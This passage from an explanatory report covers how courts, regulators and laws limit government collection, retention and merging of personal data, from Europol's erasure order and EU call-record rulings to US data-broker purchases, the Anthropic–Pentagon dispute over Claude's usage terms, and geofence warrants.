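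Penalties are weaker too. Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators may fine public bodies, and Belgium has largely exempted its own. *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dispute over who qualifies for this exemption. In 2019 a father complained about an online survey of pupils' well-being. The Belgian regulator found that the group running the school had breached data minimization, among other rules, and fined it €2,000, which it later reduced to €1,000. The group argued that it counted as a public body. In September 2026 an Advocate General, a legal adviser to the CJEU, concluded that the exemption does not cover a private association that runs subsidised schools.

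If the judges agree, Belgium's real public bodies will still be exempt from fines. The exemption may matter less than it seems, because a fine on a ministry mostly moves money from one public account to another. Regulators can still order an exempt body to stop a practice or erase data.

The European Court of Human Rights can review intelligence agencies as well as police. According to *Privacy and data protection*, the Council of Europe's summary of the court's case law, secret surveillance is permissible only where strictly necessary to safeguard democratic institutions, and laws on intercepting communications must set time limits and conditions for erasure. The court has also applied the European Convention on Human Rights to AI. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a peaceful one-man protest on the metro, and in 2023 the court ruled that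 Russia had violated his rights. By then the Council of Europe had expelled Russia for invading Ukraine, and Russia no longer carried out the court's judgments.

### China's rule for state organs

Unlike the GDPR, China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has no general exclusion for policing or national security. It limits collection to the smallest scope needed for the purpose and retention to the shortest necessary period. Article 34 forbids state organs from handling personal information beyond what their statutory duties require.

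The government also decides what those duties are. The main enforcer, the Cyberspace Administration of China, answers to the Communist Party leadership, and the police enforce the law within their own field. When a state organ breaks the law, its superior or the responsible department can order it to make corrections. No independent regulator can inspect a surveillance system and order the police to erase its data.

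The law has had some effect on companies. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, partly for collecting too much data, including screenshots from users' phones and scans of passengers' faces. Prosecutors have also pressed local government offices to remove personal details from documents the offices had published online.

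In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a phone app meant to contain COVID-19 to stop people from protesting about frozen bank deposits. They turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red, which barred them from transport and public places. This plainly breached purpose limitation, and after a public outcry a Communist Party disciplinary body punished five officials. But it could do so because the central leadership did not support what they had done, and it is hard to find a case in which the law restrained surveillance that the leadership wanted.

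### Europol and the order to erase

An independent supervisor can order Europol, the EU's police agency, to erase data. National police forces send Europol data to analyse, and a force that seizes a server or breaks into an encrypted phone network may pass on everything it finds, including messages from people who have nothing to do with the crime. Under its 2016 regulation, Europol could keep data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, their contacts and witnesses, so it had to work out who each dataset was about and discard data on anyone else.

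Europol's supervisor, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), opened an inquiry in April 2019 (EDPS, 2022). In September 2020 the EDPS admonished Europol for storing large volumes of data that it had never sorted in this way. Europol made some changes but did not fully comply, and on 3 January 2022 the EDPS ordered it to erase data on people with no established link to crime.

Under the order described in *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* (Riehle, 2022), Europol had six months from receiving a dataset to sort the people in it into categories, and had to erase any data it had not sorted by then. In the meantime, it could use the data only for sorting. It had twelve months to sort or erase the data it already held, and it had to notify anyone who had received unsorted data that it had erased that data.

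Europol held at least four petabytes of data, including information on at least 250,000 people linked to terrorism or other crimes, according to a Guardian report cited in ITPro's *Europol ordered to delete huge cache of unlawfully stored data*. Europol was allowed to keep data only on people with an established link to crime, and the 250,000 figure doesn't show how many others were in the files.

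Europol replied that its work, like the police investigations it supports, often takes longer than six months. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, said the potential risk of the decision "is huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). The objection has some force, because a phone number that seems irrelevant in the third month of a case may turn out in the tenth to belong to a smuggler's courier, after Europol has had to erase it. But almost anyone might become relevant to some future case, so without a deadline the same reasoning would justify keeping everybody's data.

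Even before the EDPS issued the order, the Guardian reported, Europol appeared to be waiting for new legislation that would retrospectively cover what it had been doing for six years. The newspaper's sources said the EDPS had been encouraged to "tone down" its public criticism.

The new legislation took effect on 28 June 2022, less than six months after the order and before the deadline for erasing old data. It gave Europol up to 18 months to sort new data, extendable to three years. Its Articles 74a and 74b allowed member states to retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already sent (Wahl 2023, *General Court*). Europol no longer had to erase data covered by such an authorisation.

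#### Four years in court

In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU courts to annul both articles, saying they "seriously undermine legal certainty for individuals' personal data" and threatened its independence, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*. The lower EU court dismissed the action a year later without considering whether the articles were lawful. It held that they did not directly affect the EDPS's own legal position, as the CJEU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023) reports. An Advocate General sided with the EDPS in May 2025, but the CJEU rejected the EDPS's appeal on 17 November 2026.

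Alexandersson (2026), a Swedish digital rights campaigner, points out in the commentary *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that the judges did not decide whether the amendment or Europol's continued use of the data was lawful. In their view, the EDPS had formally lost none of its powers. Alexandersson objects that the amendment still made the EDPS's order ineffective, which is hard to dispute. A supervisor has little control over an agency with allies in the legislature if it cannot defend its orders against retroactive legislation.

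Individuals can still sue, but only if they find out that they are in the files. In 2024 the CJEU awarded €2,000 to Marian Kočner, a Slovak businessman whose intimate messages leaked after Europol extracted them from his phone. According to the heading of *FF v European Union Agency for Criminal Justice Cooperation* (2026), the CJEU dismissed another person's claim that March, in a dispute about whether any damage had occurred.

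Europol also kept some data in places where its supervisor might not have looked. Correctiv's *They protect the law while breaking it*, an investigation published in 2026, describes a system set up in 2012 to filter digital evidence. Officially, Europol's IT department helped manage it, but several sources said the department had lost control of it. A former senior official called it a "black hole" for unregulated analysis. Europol said its policy for the system was still in force in 2019 and that everyone concerned knew of it.

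In June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing Europol's regulation again. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, says in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that the proposal would let Europol collect data on people outside any investigation to decide whether they are relevant. According to EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight*, Europol could also start sensitive processing without the EDPS's approval if Europol considered the processing urgent and necessary. Both groups oppose the proposal. Eunews reports that the EDPS supports a stronger Europol but wants stricter limits on purposes and retention. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

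The Commission wants to automate much of Europol's data handling, which weakens the case for longer deadlines. Europol said in 2022 that six months was too short for large and complex datasets. But AI that can process four petabytes should be able to sort suspects from bystanders much faster than a team of analysts.

### Records of everyone's calls

Telephone companies know who contacted whom, when, and roughly where each phone was. A 2006 EU directive made them keep these records on all customers for six months to two years in case the police needed them. The CJEU has since ruled on this kind of bulk retention several times.

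| Ruling | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, 2014 | Annulled the directive as a disproportionate interference with privacy |
| *Tele2 Sverige*, 2016 | Barred national laws that require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime; allowed targeted retention for serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2020 | Allowed bulk retention for a limited time under a genuine threat to national security, and retention of everyone's internet (IP) addresses to fight serious crime |
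| *La Quadrature du Net II*, 2024 | Allowed retention of IP addresses for ordinary offences too, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |

These rulings rest on the same idea as data minimization. The court treats keeping the records as an interference with people's rights, even if no officer ever looks at them. Some experts on a group co-chaired by the Commission would prefer to let companies keep everything and restrict who may see it. That would let police look back at a suspect's movements from before the crime, which targeted retention may miss. But restrictions on access, such as warrant requirements, protect people only as long as the government respects them.

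#### How governments responded

The 2020 ruling allowed bulk retention only when a country faces a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security. France has continuously declared such a threat since 1994, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament. France's highest courts accepted this approach. The emergency exception has therefore become the norm in France, and Berthélémy and Lund (2026) say the same of Denmark in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention plans*.

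Belgium's constitutional court struck down two of the country's data retention laws after CJEU rulings. The government then tried a third law, passed in 2022, that targets retention by area. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups, argue that this law is "targeted" only in name because its criteria cover almost the entire country. The court still upheld the area-based targeting in 2024.

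In practice, Italy keeps telephone and internet traffic records for six years so that police can use them to investigate organised crime and terrorism. Its data protection authority objected, but its highest criminal court found the period proportionate. A 2011 Commission evaluation found that about 90% of the records police requested were six months old or less, and about 70% were no older than three months. A few investigations do need older data, because some crimes, such as fraud and child abuse, come to light late, but Italy stores everyone's records for six years to serve them.

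In other countries the rulings did restrict what the state could get. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general retention duty for criminal investigations. Germany has had none in force since 2010. Police there have to rely on what companies keep for their own business, or on orders to preserve a particular person's data. The German government now wants internet providers to store IP addresses for three months, which is far less than the 2006 directive required.

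It is hard to say how much investigators lost, because police forces said in a 2020 study for the Commission that they could not provide reliable figures on how often the records had been decisive. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2026 study of 11 countries which found that crime fell at least a year after retention laws took effect. The fall appeared to come from people feeling watched rather than from arrests. If so, retention may also discourage lawful but unpopular activities, such as calling a journalist or an opposition party.

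#### What may change

In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed a more permissive rule in a new Belgian case. Under his proposal, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), governments could require bulk retention of traffic and location data if companies kept the different categories strictly separate throughout the retention period, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life. Szpunar concluded that the Belgian law did not meet this standard. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

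The separation would depend on software and on the honesty of whoever controls it. A government that later removed the separation would have access to years of records. Location data can also reveal a great deal on its own, because a phone's position at night usually shows where its owner lives.

The Commission has been preparing a new EU-wide retention law since 2025 and had suggested it could present a proposal by mid-2026. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the Commission had not yet published its impact assessment, and that reservations from at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain. Most governments that answered a 2025 survey considered targeted retention insufficient.

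The 2020 ruling also limits what software may do with the records. A government can make companies run automated analysis on everyone's traffic and location data only to protect national security and only for a limited time. The models must use criteria fixed in advance instead of learning their own, and a person must check every match. These conditions would rule out many modern AI systems, including a language model that processes all the records and flags suspicious people by criteria it has learned. Mildebrath and González Vidal suggest that a new EU law could also set rules for self-learning systems.

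### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

Police can also learn more about people without collecting anything new, by connecting records they already have. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that allowed this. Hesse's police had been using hessenDATA, a system built by the American company Palantir, since 2017. It could search many police databases at once and display links between people, places and events. Those databases also include records on victims, witnesses and people who reported something to the police.

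The court applied purpose limitation to each new use of data. If police obtained data by an especially intrusive method, such as bugging a home, they may use the data for a new purpose only if a similarly serious reason would justify collecting it again.

The court also held that automated analysis is an interference in its own right, because linking many harmless records can reveal something that was in none of them. How serious the interference is depends on the data and the method. Searching for two cases with the same phone number is fairly minor, while looking for patterns across all police files or assessing a person's dangerousness is much more serious. Police may use such serious forms of analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as a person's life, and only when there are specific signs of danger. The legislature can allow analysis in less serious cases if it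 restricts the data and the methods enough.

Neither law met this standard. The court struck down Hamburg's law, which the police had not yet used. It let Hesse's law stay in force under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023 to give the state time to write a new one.

Hesse amended its law that July and kept hessenDATA. Bavaria bought its own Palantir system and tested it with real people's data before passing a specific law for it, despite objections from the state's data protection commissioner. The Bavarian parliament passed the law in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, a Berlin organisation that brought the original complaints, has challenged the new laws in Hesse and Bavaria.

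More German police forces have this kind of software now than before the ruling. But the new laws contain restrictions on data and methods that Hesse's old one lacked, and the court can strike down these laws too if the restrictions are too weak. The ruling limits how police may search existing records, so the records remain. A future government that ignored the court could lift the restrictions in the software within days.

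### Three minutes in New Hampshire

The US state of New Hampshire has one of the strictest limits on any police database. Its police may use cameras that read licence plates and check them against a list of wanted vehicles, such as stolen cars. If a plate is not on the list, state law requires the system to destroy the record within three minutes so that nobody can recover it. Police may not send it anywhere else in the meantime. They can keep a record if, for example, the match leads to an arrest or a citation, or identifies a missing person's car.

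New Hampshire's three-minute limit gives police enough time to check a plate against a list and alert an officer, but not to build up a history of where people drive. Flock Safety, a large American supplier of plate readers, keeps records for 30 days by default. With 30 days of records from enough cameras, AI could pick out the cars that regularly park near a mosque or a union office.

New Hampshire's legislators accepted that the limit would hinder some investigations. If someone finds a body in a house in the morning, detectives cannot use plate reader records to check which cars passed during the night. The law covers only plate readers, so police can still ask a phone company or a shop with a security camera for other evidence.

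Because the legislature has set a deadline for deleting plate records, nobody has to decide whether keeping a particular one is "necessary". A technician can program the deadline into the system, and an inspector can test it by driving past a camera and checking four minutes later whether the record is gone.

### Why some limits held

A precise deadline was not enough to bind Europol, whose six-month limit was about as clear as New Hampshire's three minutes. The EDPS had derived the limit from an ordinary EU regulation, which the EU's legislators could change by an ordinary vote. The German court and the CJEU based their rulings on constitutional rights, which a simple majority can't remove, so governments had to write new laws within those rulings, or at least claim to. France's permanent emergency shows that a government can formally comply with a court's ruling and still keep the data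 if its national courts let it.

Whether data is deleted also depends on who holds it. When a court strikes down a retention law, telephone companies no longer have to store records they don't need for billing, and many will delete them to save money. The police cannot prevent this without a new law. Europol, however, had the disputed data on its own computers, so the data would remain until Europol erased it.

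Agencies fight hardest to keep data they already use. New Hampshire's police never had a large archive of car journeys, so no investigation came to depend on one. Europol, by contrast, could point to current cases that would be harmed if it lost the data.

But a state can give up an established database when politicians want it to. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people who had been arrested but never convicted. The government at the time planned to keep most of the DNA profiles for six years. The parties that took power in 2010 had campaigned against this, and in 2012 they passed a law under which the authorities deleted more than 1.7 million profiles. The ruling gave them a reason to act, but the deletions also depended on the change of government.

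New Hampshire's limit is no more secure than Europol's, since the state legislature could repeal it in a single session. But after a repeal, New Hampshire's police would have no old data to use. Europol still had its old data when the law changed, so legislators could make them available again.

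## Can a government buy or merge data it may not collect?

In the United States, the government often can. An agency that needs a warrant to demand someone's location history from a phone company can buy similar records from a data broker, a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells it. The agency can also ask another agency for information people provided to pay taxes or see a doctor. Purpose limitation would restrict both practices, but US law includes only parts of it.

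### From a weather app to an agency

Suppose a woman opens a free weather app on her way to a union meeting, and the app requests her phone's location. Data minimization would limit the app to a rough location, and storage limitation would require the app to delete it soon afterwards. No general US federal law requires either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and some states, including Maryland, have stricter rules.

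To fill an advertising space, the app sends the phone's details to an advertising exchange, which auctions the space in a fraction of a second. The details usually include an advertising ID, which lets companies recognise the phone, and often its coordinates. The exchange passes the details to dozens or hundreds of possible bidders. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated in 2022 that this happened 747 times a day for the average American. Purpose limitation would prevent this sharing of the coordinates, because the woman provided them to get a forecast. Maryland bans the sale of precise location data, but federal law has no general ban.

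Losing bidders in an online ad auction also receive the details about the person who would see the ad, so a data broker can join, bid low and keep everything it receives. Purpose limitation rules would let bidders use the data only to decide on a bid, and storage limitation rules would then require them to delete it. In the United States, these limits come mainly from the ad exchanges' own contracts and from FTC orders against individual brokers.

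Some brokers get location data directly from apps, without an exchange. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court brief from the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, describes how the broker X-Mode paid developers to put code in their apps that sent users' locations to X-Mode.

The broker stores the woman's location under her advertising ID, with the other places her phone has been. The file doesn't include her name, but it shows where she sleeps. An agency then buys access, a sale that purpose limitation would also forbid. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data, but it covers only demands made to communications and computing providers, and data brokers are neither. In 2024 Congress banned brokers from selling sensitive data to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea,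 but did not ban sales to American agencies.

European law has a rule against almost every step of the data trade, but the trade continues in Europe. In 2024, reporters from netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany as a free sample from an American broker.

### Why the government says buying is not a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not cover some records that people share with a bank or phone company. The court limited this exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that the government needs a warrant to demand seven days of a phone's location history. In June 2026 it extended that reasoning to shorter periods.

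Both rulings concerned data that the government had forced a company to hand over. Agencies argue that a purchase forces nobody, because the broker sells willingly and other customers could buy the same data. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases. According to the brief by ACLU and CDT, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has also argued that intelligence work may be a "special need" outside the ordinary warrant rule, and that the seller can consent to the sale on its own.

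The court in *Carpenter* was worried about how much a location history reveals, and the record of the woman's trip to the union meeting reveals the same thing whether an agency demands it or buys it. That is a reason to restrict purchases too, even though it seems odd to forbid a detective to buy what any advertiser can buy. An advisory panel to the intelligence director wrote in 2022 that the government "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry tracking devices. People now carry them voluntarily, and the government can buy the data they produce.

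### What agencies have bought

The known purchases are large, although agencies rarely publish their contracts. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. X-Mode sold data from a weather app and from popular Muslim prayer and dating apps to the military. The National Security Agency (NSA) and several other parts of the Pentagon have bought records of internet traffic that can reveal which websites a person visits. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, one such database, reportedly sold to several branches of the military, grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The FBI, the Internal Revenue Service and immigration agencies have also bought from data brokers.

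The Defense Intelligence Agency disclosed in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. It kept this data in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from agency officials. According to the agency's memo, officials had given that approval five times. That is not mass surveillance by most definitions, but the approval requirement was an internal policy, which the agency could change without asking a court or telling the public.

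#### The 2024 framework

In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a policy framework for commercially available information, the government's term for data that anyone, including an agency, can buy. The framework calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data but doesn't list even location tracking as automatically sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset is sensitive based on whether it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a "de minimis" volume of data on activities that reveal someone's "pattern of life" over an extended period. The agency also chooses safeguards from a list that includes restricting access, requiring written approval and deleting Americans' details.

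The framework includes a minimization rule, which requires agencies to limit their collection of sensitive personal information "to the maximum extent ...", consistent with their "mission or administrative need". This resembles the GDPR's necessity test, but no outside regulator can tell an agency that it has defined its mission too broadly. The framework also covers only intelligence agencies, so it does not bind Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people.

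AI can make purchased data more revealing. Just Security notes that older software mostly linked datasets through shared identifiers, such as a phone number, while a language model can read unsorted text and infer what the writer believes. An analyst could ask such a model who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest against ICE. The 2024 framework does not address how these capabilities affect its safeguards. In June 2026, the Trump administration withdrew a separate Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security.

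### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued publicly over the gap in the law. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024, and a version for national security customers since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for that version banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

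In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for those two uses. According to the court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop the exceptions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

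Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. Its chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the government can legally buy "detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing, and associations" without a warrant. AI could then combine those scattered records into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population at once. But Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

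The Pentagon replied that the restriction was unnecessary. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". But Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as surveillance. By that definition, Parnell's statement could be true even if the Pentagon used an AI model to analyze purchased data on the movements of millions of Americans, so it may not answer Anthropic's concern.

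The Pentagon had a better argument about who should decide. A private company answers to its owners, can change its terms whenever it likes, and might cut off a military system during an operation. Anthropic answered that it had never tried to limit the use of Claude case by case and that it would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Still, limits on surveillance would be more secure in a law than in one supplier's contract.

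#### What other companies accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Its first contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and restricted only the monitoring of "private information". According to Axios reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), this left the Pentagon free to use data from brokers. A few days later the two sides added a clause, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal data. The deal also excludes the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies unless they sign a new agreement.

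The clause covers the practice Amodei had described, so the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some limit on it. The clause's weak points are the words "deliberate" and "intentionally", as Tech Policy Press's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* points out. According to the ACLU and CDT brief, agencies buy worldwide datasets, claim to be looking for foreigners, and treat the collection of Americans' data as unintentional. OpenAI runs its models on its own cloud servers and says this lets it check for violations, and it could end the contract if it found one.

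Google's terms give it less control. They reportedly include limits on domestic mass surveillance, but Google cannot veto a use and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but management went ahead. In 2018, staff protests made Google give up a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

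By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic was not among them. A restriction in one company's contract can't do much to limit a customer with eight other suppliers.

#### The lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of these laws to the federal appeals court in Washington.

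Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), she found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

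The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that this law covers a supplier that can "manipulate" how its product works, whatever its motives, and that Anthropic does this whenever it trains a new version of Claude. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law concerns deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

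On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

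Neither court has decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased records. Judge Lin noted in March that everyone, including Anthropic, accepted the Pentagon's right to switch to a supplier that allows all lawful uses. So even if Anthropic wins both cases, the Pentagon can keep buying Americans' data and analyse it with another company's model.

### Merging the government's own files

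The government also holds a great deal of data that it did not buy. The Privacy Act of 1974, the main federal law on how agencies share this data, is largely a purpose limitation law. An agency may not pass a person's record to another agency without the person's written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies.

The broadest exception allows sharing for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency initially decides which uses are compatible. It publishes a notice, waits 30 days for comments and can then start sharing. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that the old and new purposes must show "some meaningful degree of convergence", which still leaves agencies considerable discretion. Another exception lets an agency give records to law enforcement on written request. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement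 before agencies match two databases to check who qualifies for benefits, but it exempts many law enforcement matches.

The act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out most of the people ICE is looking for. Someone who sues for damages must prove a financial loss and show that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully. The act also gives courts little power to stop agencies from sharing data. Opponents of the recent mergers have therefore relied heavily on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned.

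On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an order against "information silos". It directed agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records, give designated officials full access to them, and seek "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so the Privacy Act of 1974 remains in force. But the order treated the separation of databases as a cause of waste and fraud, whereas Congress had treated it as a protection when it passed the Act.

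Keeping agencies' data separate does cost money. When the Treasury got temporary access to the Social Security Administration's complete list of deaths, it prevented or recovered more than $31 million in improper payments within five months. A match like that has a narrow purpose and needs only a few facts about each person, so even a strict purpose limitation rule could allow it. The sharing for immigration enforcement was much harder to reconcile with the purposes for which people had provided their data.

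#### Tax records

Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax records in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to use them against its enemies. The law lists who may receive which records and on what conditions. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE under an exception for criminal investigations. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

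A federal judge in Washington suspended the arrangement in November 2025. The exception requires the requesting agency to already know the taxpayer's name and address and include them in its request, but many of ICE's requests had no usable address. In February 2026 the judge found that the tax service had broken the law about 42,695 times. That same month, an appeals court in a separate case declined to block the agreement, so ICE could obtain tax data under it if its requests met the law's conditions.

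#### Social Security records

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its file of people who have died. Banks and employers check this file, so anyone listed in it can lose the ability to earn wages or use a bank account. The Trump administration wanted to pressure these people into leaving the country, and changing their records let it do so without having to find or arrest them.

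A judge in Maryland had meanwhile restricted the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, in its access to Social Security data. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June 2025 while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted that team members had shared data through an unapproved outside server. One member had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to examine voter rolls and overturn election results in certain states. The agency had not found evidence that the group received any data.

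#### Health records

In July 2025 the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, agreed to let ICE search data on nearly 80 million enrollees. A group of states sued, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the sharing of their residents' data for immigration enforcement. He found that the government had reversed a long-standing policy without properly considering the consequences.

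The agencies then wrote a fuller justification. In December 2025, the judge allowed them to share basic details such as addresses, birth dates and immigration status, but not medical information or data on citizens and permanent residents. ICE needs an address to find someone. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that ICE was using a Palantir tool that mapped possible deportation targets and scored how likely each address was to be current. The tool drew partly on data from the health department.

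The tax law was the most effective of these limits because a judge could check each request against a list of conditions. In the Medicaid case, the government could fix much of the problem by explaining itself better. None of these rulings stopped people from worrying about what happens to their data. An immigrant who expects a hospital to lead ICE to their home may avoid treatment regardless of what the court has allowed.

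### Cutting off the supply

Regulators can also try to stop brokers from having the data. In January 2024, X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, accepted the FTC's first ban on selling sensitive location data, such as visits to clinics and places of worship. In December 2024, the FTC announced similar orders against Mobilewalla and against Gravy Analytics, whose subsidiary Venntel had supplied federal agencies. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla had collected data from advertising auctions it did not win, and had analysed the race of people who took part in the George Floyd protests. Mobilewalla's order forbids it to collect data from these auctions for any purpose other than bidding. This purpose limitation rule would have kept the woman's location out of the broker's files, but the order binds only Mobilewalla.

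The orders are also weakest against governments. The order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel has exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it does not fully stop the two companies from supplying data to government agencies.

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, covers the more than 500 data brokers that have to register with the state. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single deletion request to all of them through a state website. Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August, must check for new ones at least every 45 days, and must keep deleting any new data they acquire about the same people. The penalty is $200 per request for each day of delay, so a broker that ignored 10,000 requests for a month could owe $60 million. People can also submit their phone's advertising ID, so a request can cover location records that don't include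 a name.

Brokers had up to 90 days to process a request and report back, so the first round could last until the end of October. Independent audits of whether they delete the data begin only in 2028. The law also depends on people signing up, so if a million Californians did, brokers could still sell data on about 97% of the state's residents. It doesn't cover public records, such as voter rolls, or data that a company collects from its own customers. A broker's deletion also doesn't erase the copy that an agency has already bought.

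## Does deleting data early keep it from the state?

Deletion works best when it happens before anyone else has a copy. Geoghegan (2024) writes in *Google’s Location Data Policy Update*, an analysis for the US privacy group EPIC, that police "cannot access data that was never collected" or that a company no longer keeps. The best test of this claim is Google's Location History, a record of where users had taken their phones. American police searched it thousands of times a year until 2025, when Google moved the data to where the company itself could not access it.

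### How a geofence warrant works

A geofence warrant orders a company to identify the people whose phones were in a particular place at a particular time, whereas an ordinary warrant usually starts with a suspect.

Google could answer such warrants because it kept every user's Location History in one database. The service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Location History was off by default, but Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, and more than 500 million did, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

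Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. According to company figures quoted in beSpacific's *Google says geofence warrants make up one-quarter of all US demands* (2021), it received 982 in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020. Federal agencies sent 4% of them, and state and local police sent the rest.

The Supreme Court case began with a robbery. On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had come from the corner of a nearby church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. On 14 June they got a warrant for a circle around the credit union with a radius of 150 metres. It followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

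1. Google gave the police the locations, without names, of 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, including outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google handed over their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

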